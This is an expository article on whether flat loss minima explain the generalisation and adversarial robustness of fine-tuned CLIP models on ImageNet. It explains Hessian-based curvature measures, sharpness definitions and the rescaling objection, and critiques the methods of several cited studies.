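# Flat minima and the generalisation of adversarially robust vision-language models on ImageNet

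## Robust CLIP models, ImageNet test sets and the idea of a flat minimum

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until a measure of error called the loss is low on the training data. Training ends at or near a minimum of the loss. The minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. Since the 1990s some researchers have argued that networks at flat minima make fewer mistakes on new data than networks at sharp ones.

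The same argument now appears in work on vision-language models, which process images together with text. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) measured flatness in several versions of one such model, CLIP, that had been trained further on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They concluded that sharp minima leave a model open to adversarial attacks, which are small, deliberate changes to an image that make the model misclassify it. They also listed flatness as one of three conditions for handling images unlike the training data.

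### How CLIP classifies an image

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which map their inputs to vectors, called embeddings, in the same space. Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 pairs. The objective raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of each image with its own text and lowers its similarity to the other texts in the batch.

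That is enough to build a classifier. Someone who wants to sort photographs into the ImageNet classes writes a caption for each class, such as "A photo of a crane.", and runs all the captions through the text encoder once. A new photograph goes through the image encoder, and the prediction is the class whose caption has the most similar embedding:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \cos\big(f_\theta(x),\, g(t_k)\big)$$

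Here $f_\theta$ is the image encoder with weights $\theta$, $x$ the photograph, $g$ the text encoder and $t_k$ the caption for class $k$. A softmax turns the scaled similarities into a probability for each class. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class.

The wording of the captions affects accuracy. "Crane" alone could mean the bird or the machine, and ImageNet has a class for each. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points of ImageNet accuracy by putting the label into a sentence, and another 3.5 by averaging over 80 different sentences. Their best model then reached a zero-shot accuracy of 76.2%, meaning that it classified that share of the test images correctly without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. The original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, reached the same accuracy after training on all of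 them.

### What fine-tuning on ImageNet gains and loses

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model, here on the labelled ImageNet photographs. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned all the weights of the best CLIP model, which raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 86.2%. But its mean accuracy fell from 73.4% to 68.6% on five test sets that show ImageNet classes in other kinds of image.

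Training only a linear classifier, a gentler method, has some of the same effect. Radford and colleagues kept the image encoder fixed and fitted a new classifier to its embeddings. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, but accuracy fell by 4.7 points on artistic renditions and by 2.8 on sketches. They said they could not confidently explain this.

ImageNet accuracy is a poor indicator of how much fine-tuning damages a model's accuracy on shifted images. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model at two learning rates, one ten times the other. The two versions differed in accuracy by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 points on the shifted images.

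*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation for the effect in its title, using a toy network with two linear layers. A matrix $B$ turns an input $x$ into features, and a vector $v$, the head, turns the features into an output $v^\top B x$. Suppose pretraining has made $B$ nearly right, and let the rows of a matrix $X$ be the fine-tuning inputs. The gradient of the squared training error with respect to $B$ is zero along every input direction $u$ absent from the fine-tuning data ($Xu = 0$). Fine-tuning therefore changes the features only along the directions that the data span, while the head adapts to the changed features. An input with a large component outside the span still produces largely old features, which the new head no longer fits.

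Linear probing, which trains the head and freezes $B$, avoids this. Across ten distribution shifts, Kumar and colleagues found that full fine-tuning scored 2 points higher than linear probing on images like the training data but 7 points lower on the shifted ones. Fine-tuning could do better on both when the pretrained features were poor or the shift was small.

I don't think a bad starting head can be the whole reason in CLIP's case.

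Kumar and colleagues recommend fitting the head before fine-tuning the whole model, so that the features change less. Wortsman and colleagues in effect started from a good head, since they began with the caption embeddings, but their model still lost almost five points on the shifted images.

### Crafted adversarial images

An attacker who knows a model's weights can do more harm than any change of image style. The attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss most while staying within a size limit $\epsilon$:

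$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

The l-infinity norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. Image files usually store each colour value on a scale from 0 to 255, so a limit of 4/255 lets every value move up or down by at most four steps. A viewer hardly notices changes this small, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and the attacker can shift all of them in a harmful direction at once.

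Projected gradient descent (PGD) finds such a perturbation in small steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \gamma\, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_{x}\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x^t), y))\big)$$

At each step the attacker computes how the loss depends on every pixel value, moves each value by $\gamma$ in the direction that raises the loss, and clips the result back into the permitted range (the operation $\Pi$). Chopra and colleagues generate their training attacks with ten steps of 1/255. Four steps are enough to reach the edge of the permitted range, and the other six can correct the perturbation.

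A badly tuned attack makes a model look more robust than it is. AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks that need no hand-tuning, reduces this risk. It counts an image as correctly classified only if the model gets it right under all four. Chopra and colleagues label their test AutoAttack but ran only one of the four, APGD-CE, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Running the other three could only lower the measured accuracy, so their robust accuracies are best read as upper bounds. Robust accuracy also depends on the size limit for the perturbation. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, give 1/255 as an example of the usual limit, and a model's accuracy at 1/255 is weak evidence of its accuracy at 4/255.

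### The ImageNet test sets

The natural adversarial images in ImageNet-A are unmodified photographs from 200 ImageNet classes that a ResNet-50 misclassified. The selection targeted that network, not CLIP, and the best version of CLIP classified 77.7% of them correctly in zero-shot tests by Wortsman and colleagues. PGD, by contrast, perturbs images using the gradients of the model being tested.

Three further test sets differ from ImageNet in other ways. ImageNet-V2 differs least, because its makers collected new photographs by closely following the original procedure. ImageNet-R contains renditions, such as paintings and sculptures, of 200 classes. ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches, which lack most of the colour and texture of photographs.

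Researchers disagree on how to classify ImageNet-A. Wortsman and colleagues treat it as a natural distribution shift and average its results with those for ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, a set of images of objects in varied scenes. Chopra and colleagues call only V2, R and Sketch out-of-distribution (OOD) within the ImageNet family, and report ImageNet-A separately with a variant, ImageNet-A-Plus.

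Keeping it separate is the better choice, because three outcomes are at stake and they can move in opposite directions:

- robust accuracy, on images under a stated attack of a stated strength;
- OOD accuracy, on the shifted images of V2, R and Sketch;
- accuracy on natural adversarial images, chiefly ImageNet-A.

In experiments by Chopra and colleagues, one kind of adversarial training raised a small CLIP model's accuracy on attacked ImageNet images from 0% to 24.4% but lowered its accuracy on unmodified ImageNet-A photographs from 32.7% to 5.1%. Their summary score, average adversarial accuracy, obscures this trade-off because it is the mean of three accuracies under attack and the accuracy on unmodified ImageNet-A and A-Plus photographs. The original CLIP model fails almost completely under attack but still scores 8.82, nearly all of it from the unmodified photographs. Their average OOD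 accuracy is also a mixture, with half of it coming from eight unrelated datasets such as Flowers102 and EuroSAT.

Comparisons of OOD accuracy also need to account for ImageNet accuracy. Among models trained only on ImageNet, accuracy on shifted images rises predictably with ImageNet accuracy, so a model may do better on sketches merely because it is a better classifier. Wortsman and colleagues therefore also use effective robustness, which is the accuracy on shifted images beyond what ImageNet accuracy predicts. Zero-shot CLIP has high effective robustness, and ordinary fine-tuning removes much of it.

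### Four ways to fine-tune CLIP

WiSE-FT (Wortsman et al.) fine-tunes CLIP in the ordinary way and then takes a weighted average of the pretrained weights $\theta_0$ and the new weights $\theta_1$, $(1-\alpha)\theta_0 + \alpha\theta_1$. It is designed to keep accuracy on images from shifted distributions and uses no adversarial images.

TeCoA trains the image encoder on adversarial images. For each photograph, PGD searches for the perturbation that most weakens the match with the correct class's caption, and the weight update then strengthens that match.

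FARE does not use labels (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025, *Quality Text, Robust Vision*). The attack changes an image to move its embedding as far as it can from the embedding that the original CLIP gives the unmodified image, and training reduces the squared distance between the two, $\|f_\theta(x') - f_{\theta_0}(x)\|^2$.

PMG-AFT extends TeCoA's objective by penalising class probabilities that differ from those of the original CLIP. Xing and colleagues describe this penalty as a Kullback–Leibler divergence.

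None of these objectives contains an explicit term for flatness, so any flatness in the resulting models is a by-product. WiSE-FT is the only one of the four that moves the weights back towards their pretrained values. FARE and PMG-AFT constrain the model's outputs, but very different weights can produce similar outputs.

### The displaced valley

In a network with a single weight, the training loss plotted against that weight forms a valley, and training puts the weight at the bottom. Suppose the loss on test images forms a valley of the same shape, shifted slightly to one side. The trained weight then sits a short way up the wall of the test valley, which raises the test loss above its minimum, and by more in a narrow valley than in a wide one. For a small shift $s$, the extra loss is about $\tfrac{1}{2}hs^2$, where $h$ is the curvature at the bottom, so it is proportional to the curvature.

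Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in *Flat Minima* (1997) that weights at a flat minimum can be specified with little precision, so the network has a short description, and that networks with short descriptions overfit less. Nitish Keskar and colleagues later drew the displaced curves in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), and found that large-batch training tended to end in sharper minima and generalise worse. Both papers dealt with test data from the same source as the training data.

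The flat-minimum argument is weaker under distribution shift, because a flat training loss does not guarantee a flat loss on other images. The loss on ImageNet-V2 may well be a slightly displaced copy of the training loss, but the loss on sketches could have a different shape or be higher everywhere. In the toy network of Kumar and colleagues, changing $B$ along an input direction absent from the training data leaves the training loss unchanged, so the training loss is perfectly flat in that direction. Yet these are the directions along which fine-tuning makes its large errors on shifted inputs.

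WiSE-FT offers some indirect evidence in favour of flat minima. Averaging the weights of two independently trained networks normally yields a useless classifier, but Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stays high all along the straight line from CLIP's pretrained weights to the fine-tuned ones. The midpoint is more accurate than either end, with 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the shifted sets. However, this line is only one direction among millions, and they leave open how the shape of the loss relates to error under shift.

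### Moving the weights and moving the pixels

Flatness describes how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the weights when the images stay fixed, whereas an adversarial attack exploits the loss's sensitivity to small changes in the pixels when the weights stay fixed. The two sensitivities are easy to confuse because both involve a loss that rises steeply under a small change.

In a linear classifier with score $w \cdot x$, sensitivity to pixel changes differs from sensitivity to weight changes. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to $\epsilon$ can shift the score by up to $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. A weight change of length $\rho$ can shift it by up to $\rho$ times the length of the image vector. Shrinking the weights therefore reduces the shift an attacker can cause, but not the shift a weight change can cause.

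The sharpness of a minimum and adversarial vulnerability are connected in a deep network, because for any one image, a suitable change to the first layer's weights can have the same effect as a perturbation of the pixels. But that weight change affects every image, whereas an attacker designs a new perturbation for each. Chopra and colleagues are therefore making an empirical claim when they link the two, and testing it requires measuring both.

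## How curvature is measured in a large network

Flatness is harder to measure than robust accuracy, which requires an attack and a test set. Flatness depends on every direction in which the weights could move, and a model with 100 million weights has 100 million independent directions.

The usual starting point is an approximation of the loss close to the current weights $\theta$. For a small change $\nu$ in the weights,

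$$\mathcal{L}(\theta+\nu) \approx \mathcal{L}(\theta) + g^\top \nu + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu^\top H \nu$$

The gradient $g$ gives the slope of the loss, and the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to every pair of weights, gives its curvature. At a minimum the slope is zero, so a small change $d$ in the weights changes the loss by about $\tfrac12 d^\top H d$. The eigenvectors of $H$ are perpendicular, and moving the weights a small distance $t$ along one with eigenvalue $\lambda$ changes the loss by about $\tfrac12\lambda t^2$. The loss curves upwards in that direction if $\lambda$ is positive and downwards if it is negative.

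For a network with 100 million weights, roughly the size of the smaller CLIP image encoders, the Hessian $H$ has $10^{16}$ entries. At four bytes each, they would fill 40 petabytes, or about 20 if each symmetric pair were stored only once. Researchers therefore multiply $H$ by chosen vectors and infer its properties from the results, without storing the full matrix.

### Hessian-vector products

The product $Hv$ takes two rounds of differentiation. The first computes the gradient $g(\theta)$ in the ordinary way, while keeping a record of how it depends on the weights. Taking the dot product of $g(\theta)$ with a fixed vector $v$ then gives a single number, and differentiating that number with respect to the weights gives

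$$\nabla_\theta\big(g(\theta)^\top v\big) = Hv$$

Multiplying the Hessian by a vector takes only a few times as much computation as an ordinary gradient, and the result is a vector with one entry per weight. The software package *PyHessian* (2019) uses such products to compute top eigenvalues, traces and the full eigenvalue distribution without forming the matrix.

A loss with two weights, $a$ and $b$, is small enough to check by hand:

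$$\mathcal{L}(a,b) = \tfrac12 a^2 + 3ab + \tfrac12 b^2, \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The gradient of the loss is $(a+3b,\ 3a+b)$. Its dot product with $v=(v_1,v_2)$ is $v_1(a+3b)+v_2(3a+b)$, and the derivatives of this with respect to $a$ and $b$ are $(v_1+3v_2,\ 3v_1+v_2)$, which equals $Hv$. The eigenvalues of $H$ are 4, in the direction where $a$ and $b$ increase equally, and −2, in the direction where one increases as much as the other decreases. The point $a=b=0$ is a saddle because the gradient is zero there and the loss rises in the first direction but falls in the second.

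### The top eigenvalue

Power iteration finds the largest eigenvalue by multiplying a vector by $H$ again and again, rescaling it to length 1 each time:

$$v_{t+1} = \frac{Hv_t}{\|Hv_t\|}, \qquad \lambda_{\max} \approx v_T^\top H v_T$$

Any starting vector is a mixture of eigenvectors, and each multiplication scales every component by its eigenvalue. In the example, the component for 4 grows twice as fast as the component for −2, so the vector turns towards the eigenvector for 4. Starting from $(1,0)$, the successive estimates are 1, 2.8, 3.65, 3.91 and 3.98.

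Convergence is slower when the two leading eigenvalues are close in size. Chopra and colleagues ran 50 steps for their CLIP models. If the second eigenvalue is 90% of the first, 50 steps shrink its share relative to the first by a factor of about 200, which is enough. With exact products on one fixed set of images, stopping too early can only underestimate the top eigenvalue, since no direction has a higher curvature.

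Power iteration converges to the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which may be negative. If the eigenvalues were −4 and 2, it would return −4. If they were 3 and −3, it would generally not converge. This is probably a minor problem near the end of training. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) computed both extremes for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, and the most negative eigenvalue was usually very small compared with the largest positive one.

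### The trace, and how it cancels

The top eigenvalue describes one direction out of 100 million. The trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues and also of the diagonal entries of $H$, describes the average direction. Hutchinson's method estimates it from random vectors, called probes:

$$\mathrm{tr}(H) = \mathbb{E}\big[v^\top H v\big] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j^\top H v_j$$

The method works because the entries of each probe are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. In the example, $v^\top Hv = v_1^2 + v_2^2 + 6v_1v_2$. The product $v_1v_2$ averages to 0 and each square averages to 1, so the expected value is 2, which is the trace of $H$. With entries of +1 or −1, a single probe gives either 8 or −4, so the estimate is accurate only when averaged over many probes.

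Normally distributed entries work too, and *Visualizing, Rethinking, and Mining the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) gives that version for PyHessian. The variance of the estimate is then $2\|H\|_F^2/m$, where $\|H\|_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $H$, or equivalently of its squared eigenvalues. In the example it is $\sqrt{16+4}\approx 4.47$. Positive and negative eigenvalues can cancel in the trace but not in the sampling error, which depends on their squares. Estimating the example's trace to within 10% (one standard error) therefore takes 1,000 normal probes, compared with 100 for a bowl with eigenvalues 1 and 1, which has the same trace. Large networks usually need fewer probes than the example, because when millions of positive eigenvalues contribute, the trace is large compared with the Frobenius norm.

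The Frobenius norm has its own estimator, which uses the squared length of the product:

$$\|H\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[\|Hv\|^2\big]$$

In the example, $\|Hv\|^2 = 10v_1^2+10v_2^2+12v_1v_2$. If each entry of the probe $v$ is +1 or −1, this equals 32 when the signs match and 8 when they differ. The mean is 20, so the Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.47$. Chopra and colleagues divide the norm by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of weights, which gives the root-mean-square eigenvalue, 3.16 in the example. They do not report how many probes they used for this estimate, so its sampling error is unknown.

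Chopra and colleagues also estimate the trace separately for each block of the network, a block being one layer of the image encoder. They draw a probe $v$ for all the weights, compute $Hv$ once, and for block $\ell$ multiply only the matching parts:

$$\kappa_\ell = \frac{1}{n_\ell}\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m (v_j)_\ell^\top (Hv_j)_\ell$$

Dividing by $n_\ell$, the number of weights in the block, gives the average curvature per weight, so that large blocks do not look sharp just because they are large. One product gives the estimates for all the blocks, which saves a great deal of computing, but the curvature between blocks adds noise. If each weight in the example is its own block, the first block's estimate is $v_1^2+3v_1v_2$, which is either 4 or −2, while the true value is 1. A probe confined to that block would always give 1. Chopra and colleagues average over 750 probes, which reduces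 this noise by a factor of about 27.

Cancellation is more serious than noise, because no number of probes removes it. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, avoid the trace for this reason. They square the diagonal entries of $H$, average them and take the root. This stops positive and negative diagonal entries from cancelling, but it ignores everything off the diagonal. A comparison of the saddle with the even bowl shows the consequence:

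| Measure | Saddle (eigenvalues 4 and −2) | Bowl (eigenvalues 1 and 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Top eigenvalue | 4 | 1 |
| Trace | 2 | 2 |
| Trace per weight, in each block | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Root-mean-square diagonal entry | 1 | 1 |
| Frobenius norm | 4.47 | 1.41 |

The saddle's strong curvature comes from the interaction between the two weights, so its Hessian has the same diagonal, and therefore the same trace, as the bowl's. Of the three measures, only the top eigenvalue and the Frobenius norm differ between them. The Frobenius norm ignores the sign of the curvature, because it squares the eigenvalues. A minimum with eigenvalues 4 and 2 has the same norm and top eigenvalue as the saddle, whose eigenvalues are 4 and −2, and only the trace differs (6 rather than 2). It seems best to report all three measures.

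### The squared-gradient proxy

Even Hessian-vector products are expensive if one needs them throughout training. Chopra and colleagues have a training method that applies larger weight perturbations to sharper layers, and it re-ranks the layers every 1,000 iterations. For that ranking they use a proxy built from ordinary gradients:

$$\hat h = n\,(g \odot g)$$

Here $g$ is the mean gradient over a batch of $n$ images and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The proxy is meant to approximate the diagonal of the Gauss-Newton matrix, which is one part of the Hessian. A model with a single weight, output $f$ and squared error $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$ shows which part. The second derivative of the loss is

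$$(f')^2 + (f-y)\,f''$$

The first term, the Gauss-Newton part, is never negative. The second is the prediction error multiplied by the curvature of the network's output, and it can be positive or negative. Yu and colleagues derive an expression of the same form for each diagonal entry of a deeper network's Hessian. They note that during adversarial training the prediction error is usually large, so the second term is not negligible.

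Contrary to what Chopra and colleagues state, the proxy does not always underestimate curvature, and it does not always keep the layers in the right order. The Gauss-Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so it overestimates curvature in any direction where the Hessian's curvature is negative, such as the −2 direction of the saddle. To see how the order can be lost, suppose $f'=1$ and the prediction error is 0.5 for two weights, with $f''=2$ for one and $f''=-2$ for the other. Their true curvatures are 2 and 0, but both have a Gauss-Newton value of 1.

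Replacing the Gauss-Newton matrix with squared gradients adds another error. For cross-entropy, the two agree on average only if the labels are drawn at random from the model's predicted probabilities, but the formula of Chopra and colleagues uses the dataset's labels. At weights where the gradients of a batch sum to zero, the proxy is zero however strongly the loss curves. These errors affect only how the method distributes its perturbations, because the top eigenvalues and Frobenius norms the paper reports come from Hessian-vector products.

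### Average-case, worst-case and adaptive sharpness

A more direct approach is to move the weights and see how much the loss rises, with no Hessian at all. Average-case sharpness uses random changes, and worst-case sharpness uses the most harmful change of a given size:

$$S_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{\nu\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\rho^2 I)}\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta+\nu)\big]-\mathcal{L}(\theta), \qquad S_{\max} = \max_{\|\nu\|_2\le\rho}\mathcal{L}(\theta+\nu)-\mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

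In the worst-case measure, the radius $\rho$ limits the length of the whole change to the weights. In the average-case measure, $\rho$ is the typical size of the change to each weight, so with 100 million weights the whole change is about $10{,}000\rho$ long.

For small radii both measures lead back to the Hessian. Put the random change $\nu$ into the second-order expansion and take the average. The slope term vanishes, because $\nu$ is as likely to point uphill as downhill. In the curvature term the products of different entries vanish and each squared entry contributes $\rho^2$, which leaves

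$$S_{\text{avg}} \approx \frac{\rho^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

This is the same calculation as Hutchinson's, so positive and negative eigenvalues cancel in average-case sharpness at a small radius, as they do in the trace. Worst-case sharpness at a minimum is about $\tfrac{\rho^2}{2}\lambda_{\max}$. With $\rho = 0.1$, the saddle and the bowl both have an average-case sharpness of 0.01, but their worst-case sharpness is 0.02 and 0.005 respectively.

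Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, use adaptive versions of both, which scale the change in each weight to the size of that weight. The random change to weight $i$ then has standard deviation $\rho|\theta_i|$, and the limit in the worst case becomes

$$\big\|\nu \odot |\theta|^{-1}\big\|_p \le \rho$$

where $p$ selects the norm. With the l-infinity norm and $\rho=0.002$, a setting they use for CLIP, each weight may change by up to 0.2% of its own size. The small-radius formula for the average case changes too: each diagonal entry $H_{ii}$ now counts $\theta_i^2$ times. The purpose is to stop some harmless rescalings of the weights from altering the measured sharpness.

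Measuring worst-case sharpness requires searching for the small weight change that raises the loss most, and a poor search makes a minimum look flatter than it is. Andriushchenko and colleagues run Auto-PGD, the self-tuning attack from AutoAttack, on the weights instead of the pixels. They found that 20 steps were typically enough for it to converge.

### When the loss is the robust loss

For an adversarially trained model, the natural question is how the loss on attacked images changes when the weights move. Stutz and colleagues define average-case sharpness of the robust loss (they call it flatness, with lower values meaning flatter) as

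$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta+\nu}(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]-\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)$$

averaged over images. Their random changes to each layer have at most $\xi$ times the length of that layer's weight vector. For the worst-case version, a maximum over $\nu$ replaces the average.

The maximum over image changes is taken inside the average over images, so the attack has to be recomputed for every change to the weights. Reusing the old adversarial images can even reverse the result. For example, a linear classifier has weights (1, 0.1) on two pixels, and an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.5. Lowering both pixels by 0.5 reduces the score by 0.55. If the second weight changes to −0.2, the old attack reduces the score by only 0.4, so the model appears more robust. But a new attack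 that lowers the first pixel and raises the second reduces the score by 0.6, so the model is in fact less robust.

The same problem affects Hessians, because computing $Hv$ on stored adversarial images treats the attack as fixed while the weights vary. The true robust loss is never below the loss on the stored images, and the two are equal at the current weights if the stored attack is optimal. In that case, the robust loss curves upwards at least as strongly in every direction (where both second derivatives exist), so the Hessian on stored images can underestimate its curvature.

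Recomputing the attack after each weight change takes a lot of computation. Stutz and colleagues draw ten random weight changes for each batch of 128 images and run 20 steps of PGD after each one, which takes 200 gradient computations per image. For the reference value at the unchanged weights, they run the attack from ten random starting points and keep the strongest result, which takes another 200. The reference attack therefore seems stronger than the attacks on the perturbed models, which would make the measured sharpness slightly too low. To measure worst-case sharpness, they search for the weight change and the image perturbations jointly.

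The extra computation makes sharpness more informative. Across their CIFAR-10 models, robust loss on test images had a correlation of 0.85 with average-case sharpness of the robust loss, but only 0.27 with average-case sharpness of the clean loss. However, they computed Hessian eigenvalues on the clean loss, even for adversarially trained networks, so the eigenvalues and the robust-loss sharpness values describe different loss landscapes.

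### Batch, radius and distance from a minimum

Researchers estimate curvature on a sample of images, and the sample size can bias the estimate. Suppose one photograph has a diagonal Hessian with entries 2 and 0, and another has a diagonal Hessian with entries 0 and 2. Each Hessian has a top eigenvalue of 2, but their average has a top eigenvalue of 1 because the sharp directions differ. All three matrices have a trace of 2. Small batches therefore tend to overstate the top eigenvalue and the Frobenius norm, but not the trace.

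Worst-case sharpness, like the top eigenvalue, depends on the batch size. Andriushchenko and colleagues search for the worst weight change separately for each batch of 256 images and average the results, which gives a higher value than searching for one worst change for all the images together. They evaluate all the models in a comparison on the same training images, without random cropping or other augmentation. Chopra and colleagues computed their top eigenvalues on batches of 512, so those values are comparable with one another but not necessarily with values from other batch sizes.

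Measured curvature also depends on which weights are included. Chopra and colleagues differentiate with respect to "all trainable parameters". LoRA trains two small matrices beside each frozen weight matrix, so in a model fine-tuned with it, these parameters are not the weights that ordinary fine-tuning changes.

Changing the radius can change which of two minima is measured as flatter. The loss $0.01(1-\cos 20\theta)$ has curvature 4 at zero but never rises above 0.02. The loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$ has curvature 1 and reaches 0.5 at a distance of 1. The first is sharper at a radius of 0.1 and far flatter at a radius of 1. Stutz and colleagues found that random fluctuations during training hid changes in flatness when the radius was small, and that the worst-case loss became unreasonably high when it was large.

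Their own worst-case radius is unclear, since the main text gives $\xi=0.00075$ but a supplementary figure lists 0.003 for the main experiments. Retraining their baseline model changed its worst-case value from 6.49 to 5.1, so chance also affects this measure. The average-case measure was steadier, with a standard deviation over random draws of at most 0.3 for almost all models.

All these quantities are easiest to interpret at a minimum. Elsewhere, the slope adds up to $\rho\|g\|$ to worst-case sharpness. For a small radius, this exceeds the curvature term, which shrinks with $\rho^2$. In the two-weight example with $\rho=0.1$, adding a slope of 0.5 in the direction of greatest curvature raises worst-case sharpness from 0.02 to 0.07 but leaves the average-case value at 0.01.

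In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Andriushchenko and colleagues included only networks with at most 1% training error, to keep the slope of the loss from dominating the sharpness measurement. Models trained on ImageNet often have training error well above zero, so slope is a concern there. It is also a concern for WiSE-FT, which averages two sets of weights. The average is not guaranteed to be a minimum of any loss, so its worst-case sharpness could largely reflect slope.

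### Why loss plots are weak evidence

Papers on flat minima often include a picture of the loss as a surface over two directions in weight space, with a wide bowl for one model and a narrow pit for another. Chopra and colleagues draw theirs by evaluating

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta+\alpha d_1+\beta d_2), \qquad \alpha,\beta\in[-1,1]$$

for two perpendicular directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ of length 1, which they share across models. They describe the plots as qualitative and use them only for illustration, which is the right attitude.

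A plot of the loss along two directions out of 100 million shows little about the curvature along the rest. If the two directions are random, the curvature along each is close to the average eigenvalue, and a few very sharp directions barely affect it. A random direction of length 1 has a squared overlap of about one in 100 million with any particular eigenvector, so an eigenvalue of 10,000 adds only about 0.0001 to the plotted curvature.

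Stutz and colleagues tested how well such plots indicate robustness, averaging over ten random directions and recomputing the attack at every point. Training with smaller batches or with Adam, a common optimiser, made their models more robust, but the plotted minima looked less flat. They also tested adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which trains the model to keep its loss low after a harmful change to the weights. The resulting loss surface looked flat along random directions but was very sharp along adversarial ones.

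The scale of the axes can also mislead. When Stutz and colleagues normalised their directions by filter instead of by layer, the same minima looked flatter, mainly because the average step shrank from about 33 to about 21.

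## Why the same model can show different curvature

Many settings of a network's weights can give identical predictions on every image, yet the loss can curve sharply around one setting and gently around another. A difference in top eigenvalue between two models may therefore reflect only the scale of their weights.

### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, built their objection on the ReLU, an activation function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies its output by $\alpha$ too. If a ReLU sits between two weight matrices $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the weights $(\alpha\theta_1, \alpha^{-1}\theta_2)$ give the same output as $(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ for every input. But the Hessian changes:

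$$H(\alpha\theta_1,\alpha^{-1}\theta_2) = D\,H(\theta_1,\theta_2)\,D, \qquad D=\begin{pmatrix}\alpha^{-1}I & 0\\ 0 & \alpha I\end{pmatrix}$$

The rescaling divides the curvature within the first layer by $\alpha^2$ and multiplies that within the second by $\alpha^2$. Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has an equivalent minimum with an arbitrarily large top eigenvalue. The trace at a minimum is at least as large as the top eigenvalue, so it grows too. In a deeper network, shrinking every layer but one and enlarging the remaining one to compensate can raise many eigenvalues at once.

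Worst-case sharpness with a fixed radius $\rho$ has the same weakness. If $\alpha$ scales the first layer to length $\rho$, a weight change of that size can set the whole layer to zero. The network then gives the same output for every image, and the loss is high.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber defined flatness as the volume of the low-loss region around a minimum. Dinh and colleagues showed that this volume is infinite for every minimum of such a network, except in the trivial case where a layer is zero, so this definition, unlike curvature, makes all minima equally flat.

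They also considered changes of coordinates. Weight normalisation, a common technique, writes a weight vector as a length times a direction $v/\|v\|$. Only the direction of $v$ matters, so rescaling $v$ can make the same minimum arbitrarily flat or sharp. They concluded that a correlation between curvature and generalisation is meaningful only for a fixed parametrisation. A network's sensitivity to its inputs likewise depends on preprocessing. Robust accuracy avoids this problem because a perturbation limit such as 4/255 refers to a fixed scale of pixel values.

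The rescaling objection rules out the claim that high curvature by itself makes a network generalise badly, but it does not show that ordinary training produces such lopsided weights. According to *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021), rescaling can create gradients so large that further training moves the network to a different function. Models fine-tuned from the same CLIP weights probably keep similar layer scales if they stay close to those weights, so raw curvature is safer to compare among them than across architectures.

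### One robust network, three top eigenvalues

Stutz and colleagues tried the rescaling on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. They multiplied the weights and biases of all its convolutional layers by 2, and separately by 0.5. Each of these layers feeds into batch normalisation, which subtracts the mean of its inputs and divides by their standard deviation. The factor therefore cancels, and no other layer has to compensate.

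| Convolutional weights | Top eigenvalue (clean loss) | Robust test error | Average-case sharpness (robust loss) | Worst-case sharpness (robust loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 7936 | 60.9% | 1.36 | 6.50 |
| Unchanged | 1990 | 61.0% | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| Doubled | 505 | 61.0% | 1.27 | 6.49 |

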